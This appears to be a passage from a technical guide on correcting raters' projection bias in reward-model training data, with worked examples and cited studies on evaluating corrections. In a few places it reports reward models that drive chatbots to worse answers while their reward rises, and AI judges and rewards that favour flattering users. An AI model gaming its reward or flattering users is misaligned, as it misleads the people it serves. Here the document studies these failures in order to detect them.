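Besides the work on simulated diners in Section 6, other research has estimated a reward and an error together. Dandekar and colleagues cite a 2020 method by Gong and Zhang that infers both what people want and what they wrongly believe about how their surroundings work.

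If only a few labels come from mismatched states, the data may leave α almost undetermined, so it makes sense to start from a prior, a distribution describing which values are plausible beforehand. A Beta(4, 6) distribution has a mean of 0.4 and puts 95% of its probability between 0.14 and 0.70, which fits the estimates from snacks and catalogue orders. Using it means adding

3 log α + 5 log(1 − α)

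to the log-likelihood. This prior carries about as much weight as a study with a standard error of 0.15. If the 48-rater plan in Section 7, with its standard error of 0.09, produced an estimate of 0.2, the combined estimate would be about 0.25. Beta(4, 6) gives no weight to an α of exactly zero, so a developer who thinks raters might not project at all should set aside some separate probability for that. And if the distribution of α looks the same after fitting as before, the labels contained no information about it.

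Tired raters may choose less consistently, in which case the model needs a separate β for each rater state, with one of them fixed at 1. Many pairs of responses provide enough data to estimate the β values. The model may also need a personal term for each rater, since raters project their lasting tastes too, but this term will be hard to estimate unless raters have also said what they themselves would choose.

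### When only the user's state is known

Instructions may describe the user even when nobody notes the condition of the rater. If raters' states are unrelated to the states of the users they judge for, a reward model that receives the user's state learns a gap between two responses of roughly

m(s) = (1 − α)Δu(s) + αD_raters,

where D_raters is again the average of Δu over the raters' states. Now average m(s) over the raters' mix of states. The Δu(s) in the formula turns into D_raters, so the whole average, m̄, is simply D_raters. Solving for the true gap gives

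corrected gap = (m(s) − αm̄) / (1 − α).

The developer needs a value for α from another source and a rough estimate of how many raters were in each state, which a survey of the workforce could supply. The developer does not need to know what state a rater was in when giving each label.

To illustrate the formula with the snack experiment, suppose its records showed how hungry people would be when they ate, but not how hungry they were when they chose. Bushong (2025) tabulates the four percentages in a lecture on the experiment. Averaging the log-odds over hungry and full choosers gives the fitted gaps in the table. The correction uses the α of 0.38 estimated in Section 6 (0.378 before rounding).

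| State when eating | Fitted gap | Corrected gap | Implied share choosing the unhealthy snack | Actual share when both states matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 0.75 | 1.19 | 77% | 78% |
| Full | −0.68 | −1.12 | 25% | 26% |
| Spread | 1.44 | 2.31 | | |

The corrected spread equals the distance between the two matched groups, apart from rounding. This only confirms the algebra, because α came from the same four percentages. The 95% interval for α runs from 0.20 to 0.56, which would give a corrected spread from 1.8 to 3.3.

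A real reward model would do slightly worse, because it fits the pooled shares. These are 67% and 34%, which give a spread of 1.37, and the formula raises that only to 2.2. A developer who wants to avoid the approximation can fit the probability directly:

P(A over B | s) = Σ_s' w(s') σ((1 − α)Δu(s) + αΔu(s')),

where w(s') is the share of raters in state s'. This adds a user's state and a forecast to the average that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use. Applied to the pooled snack shares, this version recovers a spread of about 2.3.

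m̄ should be averaged over the raters' mix of states, not the users'. In the tired-rater example of Section 3, where 80% of raters were tired and α was 0.4, a reward model given the user's state learned gaps of +0.82 and −0.35 instead of +1 and −1. With the raters' mix, m̄ is 0.59 and the corrected gaps are +0.98 and −0.97. With the users' mix, which is half tired and half rested, the corrected gaps would be +1.21 and −0.74. That removes the shrinkage but leaves the tilt towards brevity.

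The correction can change which answer scores higher. Suppose brief answers are worth 3 more than long ones to tired users and 1 less to rested users, raters are split evenly between tired and rested, and α is 0.6. The reward model then wrongly scores brief answers 0.14 higher than long ones for rested users. The formula changes this difference to −0.79, which has the right sign and is closer to the true value of −1.

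The correction depends on raters' states being unrelated to users' states. They would be related if, for example, a vendor sent the items about tired users to the night shift, whose raters are probably tired too. If rater and user were always in the same state, the fitted gaps between states would already be correct, and applying the formula with an α of 0.4 would make them two thirds too large. The random assignment described in Section 7 prevents this. The formula also magnifies sampling error, by a factor of 1.6 when α is 0.38, and Section 9 covers when this added error outweighs the benefit of the correction.

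### When neither state is on record

Most existing preference data contain only a single gap m for each pair, roughly (1 − α)D_users + αD_raters, which isn't enough to determine α (Section 6). A developer can instead report the users' average taste, (m − αD_raters)/(1 − α), under a range of assumptions rather than publish one corrected reward. The table does this for the gap of 0.22 in favour of brevity in the tired raters' pooled labels.

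| α | Raters indifferent on average (D_raters = 0) | D_raters = 0.3 | D_raters = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.10 | −0.35 |

The example uses an α of 0.4 and a D_raters of 0.6, and the cell for those values is close to the true value of zero. Someone with only the labels couldn't tell which cell was correct, but they could say that if raters' own taste for brevity averages 0.6, users prefer brief answers only if α is below 0.37.

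The uncertainty grows in training. With a penalty λ of 0.1 and even starting odds, the row for an α of 0.4 corresponds to a chatbot that answers briefly anywhere from a little over 40% to about 98% of the time.

A range still helps the developer decide what to do next. The developer can separate the pairs whose winner is the same under every plausible assumption from those whose winner changes. The first group can go into training as it is, and the second is worth paying to relabel with states recorded.

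### When the chatbot can't see the user's state

A developer may know a great deal about states in the training data and nothing about the person typing. The chatbot then needs one score per response. The natural choice is to correct the reward for each state first and then average,

reward(response) = Σ_s p(s) u(response, s),

where p(s) is the share of users in state s. If the prompt contains a hint, such as a mention of a long day, p(s) can depend on it.

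The weights have to match the shares of users who are tired and not tired. If half are tired, the corrected gaps of +0.98 for tired users and −0.97 for the others average to about zero, as they should. If only 30% are tired, the average is −0.39, which favors full answers. Weighting by the raters' mix would give +0.59 and reintroduce the tilt the correction removed.

Averaging also assumes that a unit of value means the same thing to tired and rested people, which, as Section 2 explained, choices can't establish. A developer who doubts this assumption could instead compare the share of users who would pick each response. The two rules can favour different responses. Suppose brief answers are worth 3 more to the 30% of users who are tired and 1 less to everyone else. The average favours brief answers by 0.2, but users would choose them only 47% of the time. Ordinary training on pooled labels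 uses the share of choices by default, which is why the college chatbot in Section 3 left out the federal grant. Correcting each state separately at least lets the developer choose between the rules.

Sometimes the chatbot can ask the user, or give a short answer first and the detail after it, which may well be better than any average.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

Some methods for improving preference data don't require anyone to know the rater's state. Horter and colleagues use a language model as a judge. For each label it estimates D_f, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, and the label gets its own rationality parameter:

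β = σ(k(θ − D_f)).

θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. For example, with θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a label with a D_f of 0.2 has a β of 0.95, while a label with a D_f of 0.8 has a β of 0.05 and hardly affects the fit. The judge's score depends on which answer the person chose, not just on whether the question invites a mistake, so someone who avoids a well-known mistake keeps full weight.

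Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. BRU has 205 questions and CogBias has about 29,000. The researchers simulated the preference labels instead of collecting them from human raters, and made the biased answer beat the correct one three times out of four. They then fitted reward models to these labels and used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter language model.

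| Language model | Correct answers on CogBias |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 42.4% |
| Trained with a fixed β | About 1.8% |
| Trained with a β for each label | 67.6% |

On BRU the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9 to 10% for a fixed β, but the test had only 21 questions. The method's success depended on how well the judge recognised each type of bias. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by one point at most for the four types where it was right less than 55% of the time.

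Projection bias would probably belong to the second group. One of the questions describes Linda, a former student activist, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Anyone who picks the feminist bank teller has made a mistake that is visible in the answer. Projection bias is not visible in this way, because a tired rater who picks the shorter of two explanations gives the same answer as a rested rater who likes short explanations.

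A single choice reveals little about whether a rater is tired. In the Section 3 example, tired raters chose the brief answer for rested users 45.0% of the time, and rested raters did so 26.9% of the time. If half the raters are tired, a choice of the brief answer raises the probability that the rater is tired from 50% to only 63%, and a choice of the full answer lowers it to 43%. If a rater is tired and has no lasting preference for brief answers, twenty such comparisons from one session would typically raise a judge's estimate that she is tired to about 82%. A judge that read whole sessions would therefore have a better chance of recognizing tired raters than one that read single comparisons.

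The correction must account for the user's state as well as the rater's, because a tired rater's label is accurate when the user is tired too. A developer who knew both states could give zero weight to every label where the two differ. In the example, this would remove the bias, but it would discard half the labels and leave the reward for rested users depending on just 10% of them, whereas the joint likelihood uses every label.

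Lowering β for tired raters could also enlarge the preference it was meant to weaken if every label on a pair gets the same low value. A lower β treats raters as less sensitive to differences in reward, so the fit needs a larger gap to explain the same majority. A 73% majority implies a gap of 1 when β is 1 and a gap of 2 when β is 0.5.

A simpler approach is to estimate one β from people's actual behaviour. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) does this by first asking people for feedback on a reward that the researchers already know. In simulated navigation tasks, the fitted β did better than the default of 1 when the simulated person was short-sighted, but made no difference when the person was over-optimistic. The fitted β often did much worse than a model of the true bias.

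A developer could use the same calibration step to estimate α. If the developer already knows from rested users' own choices what they want, comparing those choices with tired raters' guesses about the same users shows how far the guesses lean towards what people want when tired.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it may be paternalistic to overrule raters by letting a language model decide what people really prefer. They defend their method by saying that it applies only where psychologists have long shown that people reason badly. That defence works for the Linda problem, but it is much weaker for a taste for short answers, which is a mistake only if the rater was asked what someone who doesn't share that taste would prefer.

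### Discounting old labels

Preference data also go out of date. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt a method that trains the chatbot directly on labels, without a separate reward model. At time T, a label from time t gets a weight of

γ^(T − t − 1),

with γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, the newest labels have a weight of 1 and those from 20 steps earlier have a weight of 0.36. The researchers simulated changing preferences by switching from one reward model to another partway through the data, suddenly or gradually. Their method did considerably better than the standard one when preferences changed, and no worse when they were stable.

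Discounting weights a label by its age, not by the rater's state when she gave it. A label from an exhausted rater this Friday counts in full, while one from a rested rater last year counts for almost nothing. If 80% of raters are tired every week, discounting doesn't change the bias. It also reduces precision. With a γ of 0.95, even an unlimited number of past batches is worth only about 39 equally weighted ones. Discounting would reduce the bias if the raters' working conditions had recently improved, and increase it if they had deteriorated.

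In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) point out that people seldom change all their tastes at once. Someone who once wanted concise answers and now wants detail still wants the facts to be right. Their system learns from each user's reactions and becomes less certain only about the features on which its predictions have just failed. On the PRISM ratings, with simulated changes in taste, it did 3 to 10 percentage points better than methods that forget everything at the same rate.

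PEARL learns from a person's reaction to an answer she has just received, which leaves little room for projection bias. But it treats a change in her reactions as something new to learn and keeps no record of states that recur. A user who is tired every evening might have to teach it the same preferences each time. A reward model that takes her state as an input could reuse what it learned the night before.

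### Removing a feature inside the reward model

A trained reward model can also be repaired from the inside. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, start with pairs of texts that differ in one respect, for example a concise correct solution to a maths problem and a wordy version of the same solution. They record the network's internal activations for both kinds, subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p associated with wordiness. Before the network computes a score from its activations h, they remove the part that lies along that direction:

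h_new = h − (p · h)p.

In one older reward model, the method reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.61 to 0.07. It also reduced biases against expressions of uncertainty and, in some reward models, towards answers in a particular position. Accuracy on a general benchmark fell by less than one point on average. The method failed for sycophancy because removing the tendency to agree with users who were wrong also removed agreement with users who were right. Several newer reward models had the opposite length bias, penalising correct answers for being wordy, apparently because their developers had overcorrected.

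To use this method, the developer needs texts that show the unwanted feature and texts that don't. Length is visible in a response, but the rater's tiredness isn't, so the reward model has no activation for it. Removing length instead wouldn't correct the error, because tired users in the example really do prefer brief answers and rested users prefer full ones. A reward model that ignored length would suit neither group.

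The table compares the methods on the tired-rater example. It assumes that the reward model has access to the user's state, that a judge can't tell tired raters' labels from rested raters', that the mix of raters stays the same over time, and that the last method removes length completely.

| Method | What it needs | Gap for tired users (true value +1) | Gap for rested users (true value −1) | What it suits |
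|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | Nothing more | +0.82 | −0.35 | Random errors |
| Joint likelihood | Rater's state for each label | +1.00 | −1.00 | Projection bias |
| Inverse formula | α and the raters' mix of states | +0.98 | −0.97 | Projection bias |
| Lower β for suspect labels | A judge that recognises the error | +0.82 | −0.35 | Mistakes visible in the chosen answer |
| Discounting old labels | Dates | +0.82 | −0.35 | Lasting changes in taste |
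| Removing a direction | Contrasting pairs of texts | 0 | 0 | Unwanted liking for a visible feature |

### Probe and the economic definition

Li and Zhao's *Probe*, the model of video game bundles from Section 6, is explicitly about projection bias, so it might seem the obvious model to adapt. Its weighting function takes the probability that a customer will need the second game and raises it to a power. An exponent of 0.5 turns a 25% probability into 50%, an exponent of 2 turns it into about 6%, and an exponent of 1 means no bias. A second exponent distorts the probability that the customer won't need the game. Both exponents vary by customer and by game.

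This differs from the economic definition. In Loewenstein and colleagues' formula, the same shopper overestimates her future appetite when hungry and underestimates it when full. *Probe* has no term for the present state, so a customer's exponent makes her overestimate or underestimate her needs regardless of how she feels today.

The definitions can lead to opposite predictions. Li and Zhao's customer has no current demand for the second game. Under the 2003 formula, she would project that lack of interest onto the future, so she would underestimate how much she will want the game and buy the bundle less often. Li and Zhao instead count overestimating one's needs as higher projection bias, and prove that customers with higher bias buy the bundle more often.

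Their evidence doesn't settle whether the exponents measure a bias. They tested *Probe* on purchases from Steam, a games platform, and scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed bundle purchases and false predictions of them. It scored 0.709 with personal exponents and 0.569 with every exponent set to 1, and they conclude that projection bias exists. But when they gave all customers the same biased exponents, in either direction, the score was 0.570. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from letting the exponents vary between customers, and the differences could reflect how much each customer likes bundles. The starting probability is an average over all customers, so someone who really does play more games than most would look biased too. The records also left out the options customers turned down, so the researchers had to reconstruct them.

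*Probe*'s personal parameters are still worth using. Each rater could have her own α in the joint likelihood, with a shared prior that keeps the estimates for raters with few labels close to the average. Distinguishing a high α from an unusual but lasting taste would require labels from the same rater in several states.

### If the model of the rater is wrong

Every correction for projection bias replaces one assumption about raters with another, which may also be wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much such a mistake can distort the inferred reward. Its first theorem shows that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, a model of their behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the truth and still lead to a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. The proof relies on a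 hypothetical person who departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, a case Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

The second theorem shows that if the probability of each action responds to the reward in a sufficiently regular way (strong log-concavity), the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the average error in the model of the person. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a tighter limit on the reward error. Experiments in simple grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, agreed with this. In the test with real people, a model was built from ten players' games, and the inferred reward became more accurate as the assumed behaviour approached the players' actual behaviour.

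These results are about demonstrations, where people perform a task. The first theorem doesn't apply directly to preference labels, because a choice between two responses is not a continuous action. But near-unanimous labels have a similar weakness, because a small change in agreement, from 99% to 99.9%, raises the fitted reward gap from 4.6 to 6.9.

For any fixed α, the log-likelihood given earlier is concave in the values of u, which is close to the regularity that the favourable theorem needs. It is not concave in u and α together, because the formula multiplies them, so the fitting procedure could settle on a poor combination. A cautious developer could fit u separately at α = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and compare how well each version explains the labels. With a large neural network, the guarantee fails even with α fixed, because the network's output is not a simple function of its parameters.

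A network could learn the form of the bias instead of relying on the 2003 formula, but Hong and colleagues cite a 2019 attempt by Shah and others to learn general biases from demonstrations, which found this difficult without prior knowledge. They also cite a 2021 result by Chan, Critch and Dragan that a person with a known bias can reveal more about her goals than a perfectly rational one. With mismatched labels, for example, a tired rater's guess about a rested user contains information about the tastes of both, provided the model has the right form.

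Horter and colleagues provide more recent evidence from preference labels. They added noise to their judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. The average useful change in β on correctly judged pairs was still larger than the average harmful change on misjudged pairs, but the ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12. They calculated this from the scores without training new chatbots on the noisy versions, and the biases they studied had a known right answer.

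We can calculate exactly how a wrong α affects the inverse formula's results. The corrected differences between states are (1 − true α)/(1 − assumed α) times their proper size. If the true α is 0.4, assuming 0.2 makes them 25% too small, assuming 0.6 makes them 50% too large, and assuming the 0.9 from the gym study makes them six times their proper size. Ghosal and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for β, where guessing too low did less harm than guessing too high. A developer unsure between two values of α should generally use the lower one.

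## Checking whether the correction helped

Developers usually judge a reward model by holding back some preference labels during training and counting how many the model predicts correctly. This is the wrong test for a correction. The held-out labels come from the same raters and contain the same bias, so a good correction may lower the score.

This happens in one of the Section 8 examples. Brief answers are worth 3 more than full ones to tired users and 1 less to rested users, half the raters are tired, and α is 0.6. Raters judging for rested users choose the brief answer 54% of the time. The uncorrected reward also scores brief answers higher for these users, so it matches 54% of the held-out labels. The corrected reward scores full answers higher and matches only 46%. But rested users choosing for themselves would take the full answer 73% of the time, so the correction raises the reward's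 match with their own choices from 27% to 73%.

Accuracy can also miss a change, because it counts only which response scores higher. In the tired-rater example from Section 3, correction moves the gap for rested users from −0.35 to −0.97, but the full answer scores higher either way. But the average log loss, which training minimises, worsens from 0.68 to 0.72 on held-out labels for rested users and improves from 0.63 to 0.58 on rested users' own choices.

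If the data record both states, the developer can still use held-out labels to test the full model. With the projection term kept in the formula, it should predict these labels better than an ordinary reward model does. If it doesn't, the model of the raters is probably wrong. Even if it does, the correction could be wrong, because other combinations of tastes and errors might fit the same labels (Section 6).

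### Choices by people in the state of use

A better test is whether the corrected reward predicts what people choose for themselves, for immediate use, in the state that matters, because projection bias can't affect these choices. The developer should not use the same choices to train the reward model or estimate α, since a correction fitted to them would agree with them anyway.

The test needs few choices if it uses the state where the two rewards disagree most. In the tired-rater example, the uncorrected reward predicts that rested users will choose the brief answer 41% of the time, and the true figure is 27%. An 80% chance of detecting this difference would require about 85 independent choices, or 13 people making 20 choices each if we allow for the correlation of 0.1 assumed in Section 7. For tired users, the uncorrected prediction of 69% is close to the true 73%, so the same test would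 need more than 1,200 independent choices.

No published test set records users' states, but *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes close by testing reward models against individual users' requirements. For each of 2,830 questions, it pairs a generated answer that meets the user's criteria with one that avoids them. The best reward model chose the answer that met the criteria about 76% of the time. The test does not isolate personal taste completely, because human checkers also rated the answers that avoided the criteria as somewhat less helpful in general.

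Their results also suggest that adding a user's state to the prompt may make a reward model less accurate. Ordinary reward models became less accurate when given a user's raw history, though turning the history into explicit criteria first often helped. A reward model that has never been trained on descriptions of tired readers may not use them correctly.

### Satisfaction and reversals after use

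When people use an answer some time after choosing it, the developer can ask whether they are still satisfied, or see whether they undo the choice. In the shopping experiment described in Section 7, Liang and colleagues let buyers keep or return their purchase after learning whether it met their needs. Buyers' immediate ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate judgements did not correlate significantly with the value of their decisions (p = 0.47), but immediate ratings of the chatbot trained with hindsight did. Buyers in that experiment learned facts about products rather than changing their tastes, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on ratings given at the end of a conversation.

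When checking a correction for projection bias, which users reverse their choices is more informative than how many do. Suppose two chatbots, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward, recommend a length for next month's daily briefings. If the correction works, fewer users should later change the setting, and the improvement should be largest for users whose states differed most from the raters'. An equal improvement among users in the same state as the raters would suggest another cause. Attribution bias can still distort the ratings, so actual reversals are better evidence where available.

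### Items that no state should affect

The developer can include items in the data whose correctness doesn't depend on whether the user is tired or rested, such as sums, then apply the whole method to them and check that the estimated correction is near zero. Under the inverse formula, the correction adds α(m(s) − m̄)/(1 − α) to a gap, which is zero if the fitted gap is the same for every user state. The developer should check this amount rather than α, because α is undefined when states make no difference.

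These items can reveal when a correction has treated raters' carelessness as a difference in preferences. Suppose a correct answer is worth 2 more than an incorrect one to everybody, but tired raters have a β of 0.5 instead of 1. Rested raters then choose the correct answer 88% of the time and tired raters 73%, whichever user they are judging for. A model with a single β can fit these percentages exactly by setting α to 1 and halving the value that tired people place on correctness, but both estimates are wrong. The same mistake would be much harder to notice in a question about style.

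*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and penalises reward models that strongly prefer one correct answer to another. A developer could use these prompts to check the correction by adding a description of the reader to each one. Describing the reader as tired, for example, should not raise the score of "red" relative to "green".

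Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that correcting something that needs little correction can do harm. They generated pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as jargon or vagueness, and asked people which they preferred. They then trained reward models on extra examples in which the answer with the feature lost. The models' disagreement with people's majority choice fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, two features that the models had not been favouring more than people did. Average scores on RewardBench, a widely used general test, hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed both the improvement and the harm.

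### Policies trained on both rewards

The most expensive test is to train one chatbot on each reward and have people in the state of use compare their answers without knowing which chatbot wrote which. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison in a simple game, using the two rules for comparing routes described in Section 7. The harder rule predicted people's choices better than the points rule, and training on the rewards it produced also led to better play.

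The developer should adjust λ until the two chatbots have about the same Kullback–Leibler divergence from their starting model. Otherwise one may do better only because training changed it more, or less. With the same λ, correction has much the same effect as a weaker penalty, because it widens the gaps between states by a factor of up to 1/(1 − α).

Recent studies support keeping this step. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses, and a model's score on the researchers' benchmark predicted the quality of its choices well. But when they used 17 reward models to train chatbots, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good chatbots, as long as the reward model and the chatbot had similar origins. When the two came from different base models, training often failed to help, even if the reward model had a high score.

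In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that write out reasons before choosing between answers. Their accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. A chatbot trained with one kept improving, while a chatbot trained with the other got much worse even as its reward rose. The reward model used to train the worse chatbot more often chose the right answer for a bad reason, such as the answer's formatting. Counting only correct choices with sound reasons predicted the trained chatbots' quality far better than accuracy did. However, the comparison covered only a handful of reward models, and an AI model judged the reasons.

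Testing under the conditions of use may also help. *Reward Auditor* (2025) measured the risk that reward models would fail under altered conditions and found that chatbots trained with the riskier reward models did worse under those conditions.

| Source | Test of the reward model | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 responses | 0.87 |
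| Lai and colleagues | Accuracy on three benchmarks | Trained chatbots | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Lai and colleagues | Correct choices with sound reasons | Trained chatbots | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| Ma and colleagues | Users' own criteria | Trained chatbots | 0.37 |
| Ma and colleagues | Two older personalised tests | Trained chatbots | 0.03 and 0.14 |
| *Reward Auditor* | Risk of failure under altered conditions | Trained chatbots under those conditions | −0.88 |

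The studies used different kinds of correlation, so small differences in the last column mean little. Ma and colleagues' correlation of 0.37 comes from only six reward models and could easily be due to chance.

Accuracy is still worth checking as a minimum. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), untrained models predicted people's preferences correctly only 43 to 52% of the time, and using one directly as the reward made the chatbot worse. A corrected reward that scored this low on questions with known answers would not be worth testing further.

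### When the correction is worth its noise

Correction removes a bias but magnifies sampling error. To compare the two, let G be the true difference between states, meaning the reward gap for tired users minus the gap for rested users. In the tired-rater example, G is 1 − (−1) = 2. An uncorrected reward model estimates (1 − α)G on average. If that estimate has a sampling variance of v, the mean squared errors are:

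- uncorrected: α²G² + v
- corrected with a known α: v/(1 − α)²

Correction therefore lowers the mean squared error if

v[1/(1 − α)² − 1] < α²G².

With an α of 0.4 and a G of 2, the left side is 1.78v and the right side is 0.64, so v must be below 0.36 and the standard error below 0.6. For a single pair of responses, getting the standard error that low takes about 25 independent labels for each user state. Preference datasets rarely have that many, so a developer should not correct pairs one at a time. A difference that many pairs share, such as the one between brief and full answers, is much easier to estimate precisely.

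At the break-even point, a partial correction is more accurate than either full correction or none. With a standard error of 0.6, the mean squared error is 1.0 both without correction and with full correction, which multiplies the estimate by 1.67. Multiplying by 1.33 instead lowers the mean squared error to 0.8. The best multiplier depends on the true difference, G, so the developer needs a rough idea of how large G might be.

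The condition is stricter when α is uncertain. If its estimate has a standard error of τ, independent of the error in the reward, the condition becomes approximately

v[1/(1 − α)² − 1] < G²[α² − τ²/(1 − α)²].

| Standard error of α (τ) | Largest acceptable standard error of the uncorrected difference, for α = 0.4 and G = 2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.24 or more | None |

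The 48-rater study planned in Section 7 would give a τ of about 0.09, and the prior suggested in Section 8 has a τ of 0.15. The approximation puts the limit somewhat too high, because overestimating α does more damage than underestimating it. For example, if the estimate is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.55, the approximation gives a limit of 0.47, but the actual limit is 0.38.

This condition comes from the 2003 definition, but statisticians face the same trade-off when they correct an AI judge's verdicts for its known error rates. The usual formula divides by J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, much as the inverse formula divides by 1 − α. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, cites a 2003 result that the corrected estimate can have a higher mean squared error than the raw one. Fiedler also reports that, on biology questions, one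 judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In the biology comparisons, using the same correction for both models could give high confidence that the less accurate model was the more accurate one. A developer who estimates α from one group of raters should likewise be wary of applying that estimate to another group.

A developer who has enough choices from people in the state of use may not need α. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) study a method that measures the average difference between noisy and trusted labels on a small sample, then subtracts it from the average of a large set of noisy labels. They prove that this estimate has lower variance than the usual formula in large samples. For example, if raters chose brief answers for rested users 14 percentage points more often than rested users did, the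 developer would subtract 14 points from the raters' average. This corrects an average over similar items, not each individual reward, and the final test would need a fresh set of choices.

### Signs of failure

An estimate of α at exactly 0 or 1 usually means the data contain too little information or the model is wrong, as with the careless raters above. At 1, the inverse formula also divides by zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar failure in a study of AI agents that handle transactions. An AI judge reported no defects in a batch of conversations, so the standard correction gave an estimate of zero, although human reviewers had confirmed 23.

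The estimate of α should also be fairly stable over time, because α is meant to describe how people predict, whatever they are labelling. If two monthly estimates each have a standard error of 0.09, a difference of more than about 0.25 is unlikely to be chance. A change from 0.2 to 0.6 would suggest that something else had changed, perhaps the instructions, the mix of prompts or the workforce.

A few unusual raters can produce most of a correction. To check, the developer can estimate α again with each rater left out in turn. In a study with 48 raters and a standard error of 0.09, removing one person should typically move the estimate by about 0.01. If one removal moves it by 0.05, that person's labels need a closer look. A developer who computes the standard error by resampling should resample whole raters, because resampling individual labels would hide how much the estimate depends on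 a few people.

The hardest failure to detect is a reward that favours answers flattering the user's passing mood. The inverse formula widens every difference between states, including differences a chatbot should ignore. If the fitted reward favours agreeing with anxious users more than with calm ones, correction will strengthen that preference. Choices people make in the state of use may not reveal the problem, because an anxious user may well choose the flattering answer.

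The developer can ask the chatbot the same factual questions in calm and upset wording. The length and tone of the answers may change, but the facts, warnings and disagreements should not. People rather than AI models should judge the results, because the AI judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred flattering answers about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The developer can also ask users for their preferences again after the mood has passed, although this measures something closer to what they prefer on reflection than what they prefer while using the chatbot.
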